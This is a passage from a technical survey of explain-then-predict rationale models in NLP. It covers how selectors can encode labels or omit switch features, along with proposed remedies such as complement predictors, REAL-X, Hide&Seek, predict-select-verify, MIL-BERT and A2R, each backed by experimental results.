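On AG News, counts from the full text predicted 41.4% of decisions, against 25% by chance, so punctuation and length vary with the topic even without a selector. Counts from the rationales predicted 46.8% for the 2016 model, 47.7% for HardKuma and 43.3% for FRESH. On IMDB, the figure rose from 51.2% with the full text to 57.8% with the 2016 model's rationales and 52.5% with FRESH's. It rose in all nine comparisons across four tasks, by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points.

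The baseline accounts for differences already in the texts, but selecting real evidence could also raise a probe's score. For example, a selector that keeps "AWFUL" and drops the actors' names makes the number of capital letters a better predictor of the label. A low score on both probes would not rule out a dominant selector, since one that picks "disappointed" may leave no trace in the position of the words or in the punctuation.

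### What the failure costs the user

A person who wants to dispute the verdict on the Iran review would probably argue that "disappointed" refers only to the film's length. That objection is reasonable, but it misses the cause of the verdict, which was the country. Jacovi and Goldberg give another example, in which a fictional model labels a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. The selector passes on only the word "nice". This rationale cannot establish that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, because the selector also processed the passage about sturdiness. That claim would seem safer with a second fictional model, whose rationale summarizes the review, but its selector could also have decided the label in advance.

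When the first-word and last-word model makes an error, the selector has misclassified the text and the predictor has applied the code correctly. The selector passed on "cheers" instead of "this", but "this" would have been no better as a reason, so a developer can't attribute the error to a wrong choice of words or to a wrong conclusion from the right ones. With a dominant selector, the rationale misleads the developer about what to fix. The developer might add training reviews that contain "not disappointed", which would leave the association between "Iran" and negative reviews intact.

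Someone using the model for advice would distrust a prediction whose rationale is a full stop, even if the selector had judged the review well. The rationale "disappointed" would instead make a prediction based on the country look reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical problem to train models for plausibility, because a convincing rationale can make a decision with an unacceptable basis look like an innocent mistake.

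### When the best selector is one that encodes

The probes don't show how strongly training favors such codes. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) answered this for the ideal case in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They studied jointly trained models with an objective of the same general form as the one Lei and colleagues used. These models select features, which can be words, pixels or table columns.

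They proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best possible selector picks at most one feature per input. The selector can assign each class its own position and select only the feature there. In a 145-word beer review, the predictor could distinguish up to 145 classes from the position of the selected word, without using the word itself.

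The argument also applies when the input does not fully determine the label. Each combination of selected positions can stand for a different set of predicted probabilities. Selecting even two words from a 145-word review allows 10,440 combinations, so the selector can convey both the label and how certain it is.

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the effect with L2X, a jointly trained model of this kind, on images of handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel out of 784 and still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, close to the 97.8% of a model that received whole images. To measure how much the pixel itself revealed, they used EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on random selections of pixels, which could not learn how L2X's choice of pixel signaled the digit. Its accuracy on the same pixels was 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task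 was to recognize an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy was 75.0%, but EVAL-X's accuracy on the same selections was 54.0%.

These experiments used images, and the proof describes the best solution, which training may not reach. On the digits, INVASE, another jointly trained model, had 93.1% accuracy with its own predictor and 50.3% under EVAL-X. Its selections were far more informative than L2X's single pixel, but much of its accuracy still depended on a predictor trained with its selector.

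### A definition that does not depend on the reader

Jacovi and Goldberg define Trojans by what readers expect, which makes them hard to test for. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, propose a statistical criterion instead. Suppose someone already knows that the words at certain positions v are a. If learning that the selector chose those positions changes the probability of the label, the selection carries extra information. An explanation method encodes if this happens for some set of explanations that has a nonzero chance of occurring:

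p(label | words at v are a, selector chose v) ≠ p(label | words at v are a).

The first-word and last-word code and the dominant selector both meet this definition, as does a hidden switch, which Puli and colleagues illustrate with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label has a 90% chance of matching a. If c is 0, it has a 90% chance of matching b. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

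Suppose the selector shows that a is 1. Given only this value, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, because half the time the label depends on b instead. But the selector shows a only when c is 1, so the choice to show a raises the probability to 90%.

| Case | What the predictor receives | Probability of the label from the words or values alone | Probability given that the selector chose them |
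|---|---|---|---|
| First word or last word | "this" | 50% | 100% |
| Dominant selector | "disappointed" | 60% | 90% |
| Hidden switch | a = 1 | 70% | 90% |

If a method does not encode, the last two columns are always equal, so users can take the selected words at face value. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". A method can have this property and still give a bad rationale. For example, a selector that always shows the first ten words cannot encode, because its choice never depends on the text, but those words may be irrelevant.

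The definition also covers selectors that most people would consider sensible, such as one that always shows the strongest opinion word in a review. When it shows "good", the predictor can infer that the review contains no "awful", which makes a positive label more likely than "good" alone would. This counts as encoding, although it is much milder than a punctuation code. It therefore matters how much a method encodes, and Puli and colleagues measure this as the mutual information between the selection and the label once the selected words are known. The measure is zero only if the method does not encode at all.

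### When leaving out a feature lowers the loss

A hidden switch is harder to notice than a punctuation code because everything in the rationale is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin measures injury to the heart. If the result is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can leave out the troponin result because its choice of scan already reveals whether the result was abnormal. The doctor then sees a relevant image without the test result that made it relevant.

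Puli and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They wrote reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a large language model, to predict the sentiment about the movie and to select all the words it based the prediction on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the movie. Llama 3 was not an explain-then-predict model, because it had the full text when it predicted, but its rationales also left out part of the reason for the label.

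In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) proved that the usual loss can favor such omissions under broader conditions. In their example, a cafe's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea otherwise. Ellinson and colleagues call temperature a switch feature. It matters every day, but only through whether it is below 20°C.

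The proof compares two losses. The intended loss applies to a predictor that knows only the selected values. In practice, however, the predictor receives the full list of features with a blank or a fixed number, often zero, in place of each unselected value. It can learn what a blank means. Start with the best selector under the intended loss, which includes temperature every day, and make two changes:

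1. The selector leaves out temperature on warm days.
2. The predictor treats a missing temperature as a sign that the day is warm.

Nothing changes on cold days. On warm days, the selector omits temperature and avoids its penalty λ, but the prediction stays the same because the exact temperature doesn't matter. The average loss is therefore lower than the correct solution's by λ times the share of warm days. If 70% of days are warm, the difference is 0.7λ.

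Jethani and colleagues' proof for switches requires each branch to depend on a different set of features, so that the selected set reveals the branch. The new proof doesn't require this, because the blank reveals the branch. It also covers numerical predictions and any number of classes. In the cafe example, either the blank or the selected set can reveal the branch. The choice between hot chocolate and iced tea already shows whether the day is warm, so a selector could omit temperature on cold days as well.

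Ellinson and colleagues stress that they show only that a better-scoring solution with the omission exists, and that training may not find it. To see whether it does, they ran several models on artificial data with a switch equally likely to be on either side of its threshold. A selector that uses the blank as a signal would include the switch half the time. INVASE included it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, although it mattered in all of them. The researchers' own model, which fills the gaps with random values from the data instead of a fixed number, had a median of 100%.

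The switch also accounted for almost everything INVASE missed. INVASE selected 83% to 90% of the relevant features in these datasets. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch by hand wherever INVASE had left it out, the figure rose to at least 99.8%.

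## Architectures that stop the selector from passing a signal

A code between the selector and the predictor is useful because the selector can leave the real evidence in the unselected text without penalty, and the predictor can learn what the selector's choices mean. Some researchers have tried to change one of these conditions, and others have changed which module makes the decision so that a code would serve no purpose.

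### A third player for the unselected words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* attaches a cost to evidence left behind. Its model adds a third module, the complement predictor. The predictor receives the selected words z ⊙ x as usual, and the complement predictor receives all the other words, (1 − z) ⊙ x. Both predictors learn to output the label. The selector minimizes

rationale loss + λ · max(rationale loss − complement loss + h, 0) + penalties for length and breaks,

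where the rationale loss is the predictor's cross-entropy and the complement loss is the complement predictor's. The middle term is the margin loss. It is zero if the complement loss exceeds the rationale loss by at least the margin h, and otherwise it equals the shortfall.

Suppose h = 0.5, λ = 1, and the selector uses the first-word and last-word code. The predictor makes no errors, so the rationale loss is 0. But "delicious" and the other telling words are still in the complement, so the complement loss might be only 0.05. The margin loss is then 0 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.45. If the selector instead selects the words that express the opinion, the rationale loss might be 0.10. The complement predictor can then only guess, so its loss is about 0.69 when two labels are equally common. The margin loss is 0, because 0.10 − 0.69 + 0.5 is negative. Before the length and break penalties, the total loss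 is 0.45 for the code and 0.10 for the real rationale.

The complement predictor also receives the blanks left by the selected words. If the position of the rationale reveals the label, the blanks reveal it too, and the complement loss stays low even if none of the remaining words indicates the label.

The paper proves that a selection reaches the lowest possible loss if it is sufficient, stays within the limits on length and breaks, and has a complement that leaves at least h more uncertainty about the label than the selection does. The proof assumes that both predictors have enough capacity to match the true probabilities, so that each loss equals the actual remaining uncertainty. It also assumes that such a selection exists, which is false when a long review states its verdict in twenty places, because no short rationale can leave the rest uninformative. The theorem describes the global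 optimum, which training may not reach.

### Choosing words for a label already predicted

The paper also proposes a new selector, which it calls introspective. An ordinary classifier first predicts a label from the full text, and the selector then uses both the label and the text to pick words that support that label. This is meant to improve accuracy, because a selector that has to infer the label itself sometimes passes on misleading words. But having the label also makes it easier for the selector to encode it in its choice of words, so the introspective selector is a hard test for the third player.

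The main test is the harder beer task, in which the whole text is about appearance. Rationales average eight words. For the models without a third player, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the complement to measure the information the selector had left out. This classifier did not influence the selector.

| Model | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the complement |
|---|---|---|
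| Full text | 87.1% | 51.3% (no words left) |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 model | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 model with third player | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective selector | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective selector with third player | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The predictor was almost as accurate with eight words from the introspective selector as a classifier was with the full text. The complement, which is the text without those eight words, still gave 85.8% accuracy, more than the text gave after random words were removed. Either the selector had left nearly all the evidence behind, or the blanks revealed the label, or both. Adding the third player lowered the complement's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and the model's own accuracy by only 1.7. Adding it to the 2016 model, whose selector receives no label, lowered the complement's accuracy by only 1.4 points.

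With the third player, the complement still gave 73.6%, about as much as eight random words. The margin loss explains part of this, because the selector gains nothing from removing more evidence once the gap between the two losses reaches h.

The task on full reviews is again to predict the appearance rating, and the sentence labels show whether the selected words come from sentences about appearance. When the introspective selector picked 10% of the words, 68.4% of them did. Adding the third player raised this precision to 85.7% but lowered prediction accuracy from 87.1% to 86.2%, compared with 87.6% for the full text. The 2016 model had similar precision without a third player (86.1%), but its accuracy was only 82.1%. When the introspective selector picked 20% of the words, adding the third player raised the share of the human rationale it found from 59.6% to 79.4%.

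The third player also helped in a 19-class task, naming the relation between two marked words in a sentence, such as cause and effect. With the introspective selector, accuracy from the complement fell from 56.6% to 29.1%, and accuracy from the rationale rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.2%.

In an additional experiment with tight limits on selection length, the 2016 model tended to select color words, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Because most descriptions of appearance begin with the color, the paper suggests that the model may be using a code in which some colors stand for each label. But some colors may actually be associated with better ratings, which would make them weak evidence rather than a code. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text. The three-player model selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing"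 in the positive review, and its accuracy was 80.4%.

### What people could still tell from the rest

Two human evaluators also tested the complement. They read reviews in which asterisks replaced the rationale, guessed whether each was positive or negative, and only then said whether the remaining words had given them enough information to judge. The order matters because evaluators who can answer "unknown" straight away may do so to save time.

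With rationales from the 2016 model, the evaluators answered "unknown" for 43.5% of the reviews and guessed the label correctly for 63.5%. With the introspective three-player model, they answered "unknown" for 54.0%, and their accuracy fell to 58.0% (chance is 50%). The new rationales therefore contained more of the evidence, but the evaluators still found enough clues in the remaining text of 46% of the reviews. The two evaluators agreed on 76% of a sample of 50 "unknown" judgments, so the measure is fairly rough.

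The weakest results come from the AskUbuntu search task. The introspective model with the third player scored 48.6 using its rationales and 48.4 using the complements. Without the third player, the complements did better than the rationales (49.3 against 45.1). According to the paper, the likely causes are that questions contain more informative words than a 20% selection can hold and that training often stopped before the selector had learned enough.

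The third player pushes the selector to include "Iran" in the rationale for the earlier film review, because the complement predictor would otherwise use the word. But the predictor can still learn to infer the label from which words the selector chose. The introspective selector predicts a label before it selects any words, so its rationale is always chosen to fit that label.

### A predictor trained on random selections

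Jethani and colleagues keep the predictor from learning the code in the first place. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor never trains on the selector's choices. A fair coin decides for each feature whether the predictor receives it, and the predictor learns to give the best possible answer from whatever is left:

- The predictor maximizes E[log q(y | r ⊙ x)], where each digit of the mask r is a coin flip.
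- The selector maximizes E[log q(y | s ⊙ x) − λ · (number of selected features)], where s is the selector's own mask.

Here q is the probability that the predictor gives the correct label. The predictor can train before the selector or alongside it. The two schedules gave similar results, because in both cases only the coin flips determine what the predictor learns from.

Suppose every review begins with "this" and ends with "cheers". A random mask keeps "this" equally often in both classes, so the predictor learns to give each class a probability of 50% from "this" alone. A selector that then uses "this" as a code for one class gains nothing.

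The same training removes the selector's reward for leaving out a switch. In the coin-flip example of Puli and colleagues, a jointly trained selector can show *a* only when the switch *c* is 1, and the predictor learns to be 90% confident, which gives an average loss of 0.33. The REAL-X predictor has learned from random masks that *a* alone justifies only 70% confidence, so showing *a* alone gives a loss of 0.44. Adding *c* brings the loss back to 0.33. As long as the penalty for an extra feature is below about 0.12, including *c* lowers the selector's total loss.

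Jethani and colleagues confirmed this on three artificial datasets in which a switch determines which other features matter. REAL-X selected the switch in every case, while the jointly trained models L2X and INVASE selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. To check that the improvement came from the predictor's training, the researchers built BASE-X, a jointly trained control with the same kind of selector, penalty and optimization method as REAL-X. It selected the switch in 25% to 35% of cases.

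On handwritten digits, BASE-X had an accuracy of 92.8% with its own predictor, but only 56.9% under EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on random selections. For REAL-X, the figures were 93.8% and 86.7%. This comparison somewhat favors REAL-X, because its predictor and the evaluator learn in the same way. A test with two radiologists doesn't have this problem. They ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, while the three jointly trained models ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

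On the artificial data, 3% to 11% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with less than 2% for the control. Ellinson and colleagues point out that the predictor has to handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. Coin flips also rarely produce subsets as small as a short rationale. In a 145-word beer review, they keep 72 or 73 words on average, and they keep fewer than 50 less than once in 10,000 draws. A 14-word rationale is therefore unlike anything the predictor was trained on, so its prediction may be unreliable. Ellinson and colleagues think this is probably why REAL-X predicted less accurately than their own model on artificial data.

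### Words that fit the label but not the decision

Jethani and colleagues did not test REAL-X on text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did test the evaluator EVAL-X on text, using the film reviews from ERASER. They constructed rationales that ignore the classifier's reasons completely:

1. A BERT classifier predicts a label from the full review.
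2. For each word in the review, a simple count over the training data gives its frequency in reviews with the predicted label, divided by its frequency in the other reviews.
3. The words with the highest ratios become the rationale.

The only thing this procedure takes from the classifier is its final answer. The classifier was right for 92.5% of the reviews. From the constructed rationales, EVAL-X reached the following accuracy:

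| Words in the rationale | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under EVAL-X | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

Jethani and colleagues proposed that a sharp drop in accuracy under EVAL-X would reveal a code. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at a drop of 10%, and the constructed rationales passed this test when they had ten or more words.

EVAL-X can use the words in these rationales because they indicate the label, but they may have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. If a classifier rejects the Iran film because of the country, the procedure might return "disappointed" and "dull". A REAL-X selector could do the same, since its objective rewards any words from which the predictor recovers the label.

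Random masks limit how much such a selector gains. A REAL-X predictor would treat "disappointed" as 60% reliable, rather than 90% as in the earlier example, so the selector would need words that are strong evidence by themselves. But the selector's choice would still carry information beyond the words, which counts as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition. REAL-X prevents the predictor from using that information, but the selector can still decide on a label before it picks the words.

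### Random values instead of blanks

REAL-X gives up joint training, and Ellinson and colleagues wanted to keep it. Their model, Hide&Seek, changes what the predictor receives in place of an unselected feature. Hide&Seek fills the gap with a value drawn at random from the same feature elsewhere in the data:

z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂.

Here x is the original input, x̂ holds the random values, and z is what the predictor receives. The mask m can take any value between 0 and 1, so the model can replace part of a feature's value with the random one. Suppose it is 28°C at the cafe and the random draw for temperature is 12°C. With a mask value of 1 the predictor receives 28, with 0 it receives 12, and with 0.75 it receives 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 12 = 24.

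In the cafe example, a blank temperature could signal a warm day. When a randomly drawn temperature fills the blank, leaving the real one out can mislead the predictor. If 70% of days are warm, the draw is cold 30% of the time, so the predictor would sometimes receive a cold temperature on a warm day and might base its forecast on hot chocolate. The set of selected features no longer reveals the weather either, because random sales figures replace those of the omitted drinks.

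The whole model trains on one loss, and since nothing in the mask is all-or-nothing, ordinary gradients are enough:

cross-entropy + λₜ · (average mask value), with λₜ = (t / T)² · λ_max.

The penalty grows with the square of the training step t and reaches its maximum, λ_max, at the final step T. With λ_max = 0.3, it is only 0.075 halfway through, so the model can learn to predict before the penalty pushes it to select fewer features. On a scale where 100 means that the model selected exactly the right features, the average score was 97 with this quadratic schedule and 83 with a linear one.

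On three artificial datasets with a switch, the results were as follows.

| Model | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of selected features | Typical run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 97–99% | 3–4% | 5 seconds |
| REAL-X | 88–98% | 4–15% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| INVASE | 83–90% | 1–9% | 1 hour 19 minutes |

The researchers also tried more realistic features. They took 23 correlated facts about 30,000 credit card customers, such as monthly bills and payments, and generated artificial labels with age as the switch. Hide&Seek had the best overall scores on the three tasks with a switch, at 71 to 81 out of 100, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. On one of the tasks without a switch, INVASE selected exactly the right features and scored 100, while Hide&Seek scored 67.

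On images of handwritten 3s and 8s, Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left side of the digit, where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open, but INVASE and two post-hoc methods did not. On gene data from 572 breast tumors, Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X all ranked the same two genes with known links to the disease highest, so this result doesn't distinguish the three methods.

### Where the fillers could give themselves away

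Ellinson and colleagues guarantee that Hide&Seek prevents leakage only in an idealized version, where the mask consists of zeros and ones and each random value fits the selected features, so that the combined input looks exactly like real data. The actual model uses fractional masks and draws each feature separately, which can produce odd combinations, such as a temperature of 30°C on a day with record sales of hot chocolate. A predictor that detected such combinations could identify the random values.

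The argument also treats the selected set as fixed, while a real selector chooses it from the data. Ellinson and colleagues raise this objection themselves against knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that preserve the correlations between them. When they tried knockoffs as fillers, the results were no better than with separate draws. In practice, they found no sign of leakage. Even when they raised the correlation between every pair of features as high as 0.9, Hide&Seek selected the switch in more than 99% of cases.

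None of these experiments used text, which may be much harder. Ellinson and colleagues argue that a predictor could exploit separate draws only if it first learned how all the features vary together. A language model such as BERT has already learned much about which words occur together. If a review read "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" in the middle of random words, the coherent phrase and its position would stand out. Fractional masks also weaken the original guarantee of explain-then-predict models, that the predictor sees only the rationale. Hide&Seek counts a feature as selected if its mask value is above 0.5, so a word with a value of 0.4 would be outside the rationale even though 40% of it reached the predictor.

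### Deciding first and finding support afterward

Jacovi and Goldberg take a different approach. Because a selector trained on the task may already have decided the label, they propose to make the decision openly before selecting anything. Their design, predict-select-verify, has three steps:

1. The predictor receives the full text and outputs a label, ŷ = predictor(x).
2. The selector picks a set of words h.
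3. The model checks that the same predictor gives the same label to those words alone: predictor(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

The predictor has to handle both full texts and fragments, so Jacovi and Goldberg use BERT, which was pretrained by filling in missing words, and also train it on texts with randomly selected words.

A code can't affect the label in this design, because the label is final before the selector runs. The selected words are guaranteed to be enough for this predictor to give the same label, though this is a modest assurance. The design also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from classifying only a fragment of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected 25 comparisons between explain-then-predict models and similar models that classify the full text. In 23 of them, the explain-then-predict model made between 3% and 199% more errors. The networks in these comparisons differed, so the figures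 don't show which method is best, but they show that the loss is common.

This design does not restrict the predictor's input. The decision rests on the whole text, so changing a word outside the rationale can change the label directly. If the model rejects the Iran film because of the country, and "disappointed" alone also leads to a negative label, then "disappointed" passes the check. The reader correctly learns that the word supports the decision, but learns nothing about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg accept this because they offer the rationale only as evidence, not as a summary. The design is therefore close to the post-hoc methods that explain-then-predict models were meant to replace, although its claim is narrower and a single run of the predictor can verify it.

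The check is also easy to pass. Hsia and colleagues point out that anyone with access to EVAL-X can search a review for one word that makes the model output the desired label. They also found such words without access, by training four copies of EVAL-X on the same data and choosing words by majority vote. Single words chosen this way led EVAL-X to the correct label for 84.0% of the film reviews. Like EVAL-X, Jacovi and Goldberg's predictor was trained on randomly masked texts, so the same kind of search could probably find a word that passes the verification step but means little to a reader.

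### Asking why one label and not another

Jacovi and Goldberg recognize that many selections will pass, and that some, such as the single word "nice", explain very little. They therefore add a requirement from research on how people explain things. An explanation usually answers "why this and not that?", so the selected words should show what changed the decision from one label to another.

In their procedure, a user who disagrees with the model's label names the label they expected and marks the words they think support it. The model then classifies those words alone. If it doesn't output the expected label, the disagreement is that the model doesn't treat the marked words as evidence for that label. If it does output the expected label, a search finds the smallest set of additional words that restores the model's original label.

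In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a news story reports that the phone maker Siemens says a software flaw may hurt users and the company's profit. The correct topic is business, but the model chose science and technology. An automatic version of the procedure, which starts with the longest selection that gives the expected label, found that the model would have chosen business without the headline. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the answer to science and technology. A developer can act on this because it identifies words that pull the model away from the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the procedure with examples and do not measure whether it helps users. The procedure also relies on trying combinations of words, whose number grows quickly with the length of the text.

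### When the selector's score is the decision

*MIL-BERT* (2026) removes the gap between the selector's decision and the predictor's by using a single score for both. It borrows from multiple instance learning, a method for learning from collections that are labeled only as a whole. For example, a tissue scan is labeled cancerous if at least one patch contains cancer.

The model divides a long text into overlapping passages, usually of 256 tokens, and a language network converts each passage i into a list of numbers eᵢ. For each class c, a simple layer with weights w and a constant b then scores every passage. The highest score becomes the score of the whole text:

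score(c) = maxᵢ (w_c · eᵢ + b_c).

Suppose a long review has three passages with these scores:

| Passage | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

The score for "positive" is 2.3, from passage 2, and the score for "negative" is 1.6, from passage 3. The model labels the review positive and can show passage 2 as the reason.

A model with a dominant selector in effect predicts twice, once before the selection and once after it. Predict-select-verify drops the second prediction and uses the first as the model's output. MIL-BERT uses the same score to select a passage and to classify the review, so the hidden first prediction is no longer a separate step, and there is no second module that could learn what the selection means. The model also scores each passage from its own words only, so it can't select one passage because of something in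 another.

The other passages still affect the outcome. If someone rewrote passage 1 and its negative score rose above 2.3, the label would change. The full reason for the decision is that passage 2 scored 2.3 for "positive" and no passage scored higher for "negative". The guarantee also applies only to whole passages, not to the words inside them. If "Iran" and "disappointed" are in the same 256 tokens, we can't tell from the score which of them produced it. To find the important words inside a passage, the paper uses a post-hoc method based on gradients. In one article from a left-leaning news source, this method gave the most weight to "fossil fuel industry".

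The design makes very long texts manageable. A first pass scores all the passages without storing the values needed for training, and a second pass trains only on the selected passages. Memory use therefore depends on the number of selected passages, not on the length of the text, which reached 882,343 tokens in one dataset.

Accuracy depends on whether a few passages are enough to decide the label. When predicting celebrities' traits from their posts, MIL-BERT beat the best earlier result for gender (0.783 against 0.726, where 1 is perfect) and occupation (0.549 against 0.515). It did worse than the best earlier result for fame (0.430 against 0.551) and age (0.571 against 0.618), which a single passage is less likely to reveal. When sorting legal acts by subject, it scored 69.2, while an ordinary BERT model that reads only the beginning of each text scored 73.1.

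A model can also base its decision on a passage that it actually used but that isn't good evidence. When MIL-BERT rated the political leaning of whole news outlets, its average error was 0.22, better than the previous best of 0.32. When it rated individual articles, its error was 0.69, compared with 0.27 for the best system trained on labeled articles.

Predicting age required a variant without the direct link between passage and class. It treats the scores of the selected passages as yes-or-no answers in a decision tree, and a further layer turns the result into a birth year. The selected passages still determine the prediction, but a passage's score no longer shows which answer it supports.

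## How the two stages settle on a bad rationale

A model can settle on a poor rationale even if its modules pass no code to each other and the selector has not decided the label in advance. Each module learns from the other, so an early mistake by one can shape what the other learns. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) named this failure interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*.

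### A game with two sentences

Suppose a review contains the sentences "smells wonderful" and "overall a good beer", and the rationale must be exactly one of them. The first is better evidence for the smell rating, but the selector happens to start by always selecting the overall verdict. The predictor therefore learns to rate smell from overall verdicts alone. If the selector later selects "smells wonderful", the predictor predicts poorly because it has never been trained on a sentence about smell. The loss rises, and training pushes the selector back to the overall verdict.

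Yu and colleagues describe this as a game in which both modules share the same payoff. They illustrate it with the following payoffs, written as losses.

| | Predictor fitted to the smell sentence | Predictor fitted to the overall sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the smell sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the overall sentence | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. But if the model starts in the bottom right cell, where the loss is 2, neither module can lower the loss alone. It rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor does. Game theorists call such a cell a Nash equilibrium.

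### Why a gradual switch doesn't help

In practice, the selector can change gradually. Let p be the probability that it picks the smell sentence. The average loss is then p + 20(1 − p) with a predictor fitted to the smell sentence, and 10p + 2(1 − p) with one fitted to the overall sentence. If these are the only two predictors available, the best achievable loss is the lower of the two:

| Probability of picking the smell sentence | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
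|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, predictor fitted to smell | 20 | 15.25 | 10.5 | 7.33 | 5.75 | 1 |
| Loss, predictor fitted to overall | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7.33 | 8 | 10 |
| Best achievable loss | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7.33 | 5.75 | 1 |

The loss rises until p reaches two thirds, then falls. A selector that starts below two thirds therefore moves toward 0, away from the better sentence.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities, as in the example. Each possible setting of the predictor gives its own line, and the best achievable loss follows the lower edge of all these lines. This edge is always concave, so it can curve like a hill but never like a valley. The low points of a hill are at its ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can get stuck at either end.

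A concave curve can trap training, but it doesn't always. A straight line is also concave, and a predictor that handled each sentence as well as a specialist would produce a straight line from 2 down to 1, which training could follow to the better sentence. The hill appears because, according to Yu and colleagues, one predictor trained on several kinds of selection does worse than several predictors that each specialize in one.

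### A predictor that receives a little of everything

Attention multiplies each sentence by a weight and passes all of them on, so a predictor that receives the smell sentence at a weight of 0.2 can still learn from it. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is then convex, or valley-shaped, under certain conditions. This holds, for example, for a very powerful predictor and a vocabulary where no two words have vectors pointing in the same direction. Each word can then still be identified after its vector is shrunk, so any weights above zero preserve the whole text.

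The same property makes the weights a poor explanation, because in this ideal case weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same loss as weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

Yu and colleagues therefore combine attention with selection in a model called A2R (attention-to-rationale). Its selector gives every part of the text a weight, which the model uses twice. An attention predictor receives the whole text, weighted, while a rationale predictor receives only the parts with the highest weights. The modules minimize two different losses:

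- **Rationale predictor:** its own prediction loss + λ · gap
- **Selector and attention predictor:** the attention predictor's loss + λ · gap

The gap measures the difference between the two predictors' outputs. It discourages weights that work only because the attention predictor receives the rest of the text. The selector never trains directly on the rationale predictor's loss, so a rationale predictor that has adapted to the wrong sentence has less influence on it. After training, A2R discards the attention predictor, so its predictions depend only on the selected words.

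### Testing A2R with a bad start

To create interlocking deliberately, Yu and colleagues began by training the rationale predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance, while the task was to predict the rating for aroma or palate. They then trained the whole model as usual, with one sentence as the rationale. The table gives the F1 score out of 100, which combines precision with the share of the human rationale that the model found. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

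| Aspect | Epochs on the first sentence | F1, ordinary joint training | F1, A2R | First sentence chosen, ordinary | First sentence chosen, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma | 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 31.2% | 35.7% |
| Aroma | 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
| Palate | 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 83.1% | 58.0% |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 97.0% |

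A2R often recovered where the ordinary model did not, but it failed completely in the last case. Yu and colleagues reran that case with λ = 0, so that the selector learned only from attention. The selector still chose the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to learn anything new, which a convex loss doesn't rule out.

In a second test, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review that matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The punctuation was less reliable than the real evidence but easier to learn. At 80%, the ordinary model chose the first sentence in 99.9% of the aroma reviews and had an F1 of 3.4, while A2R had an F1 of 53.2. Their label accuracy was similar (83.3% and 85.8%), so accuracy alone would barely have revealed the problem.

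On the standard beer task, with one sentence selected, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance (72.8 and 72.9). This fits the training behavior of the ordinary model. On aroma and palate, Yu and colleagues observed that it chose sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews for the first seven epochs, but they found no comparable problem on appearance.

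The improvement is less consistent in other researchers' experiments. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reimplemented A2R to select individual words. This version beat ordinary joint training on aroma (63.2 against 58.1) but did worse on palate (57.4 against 65.5).

### A correlation that the selector creates

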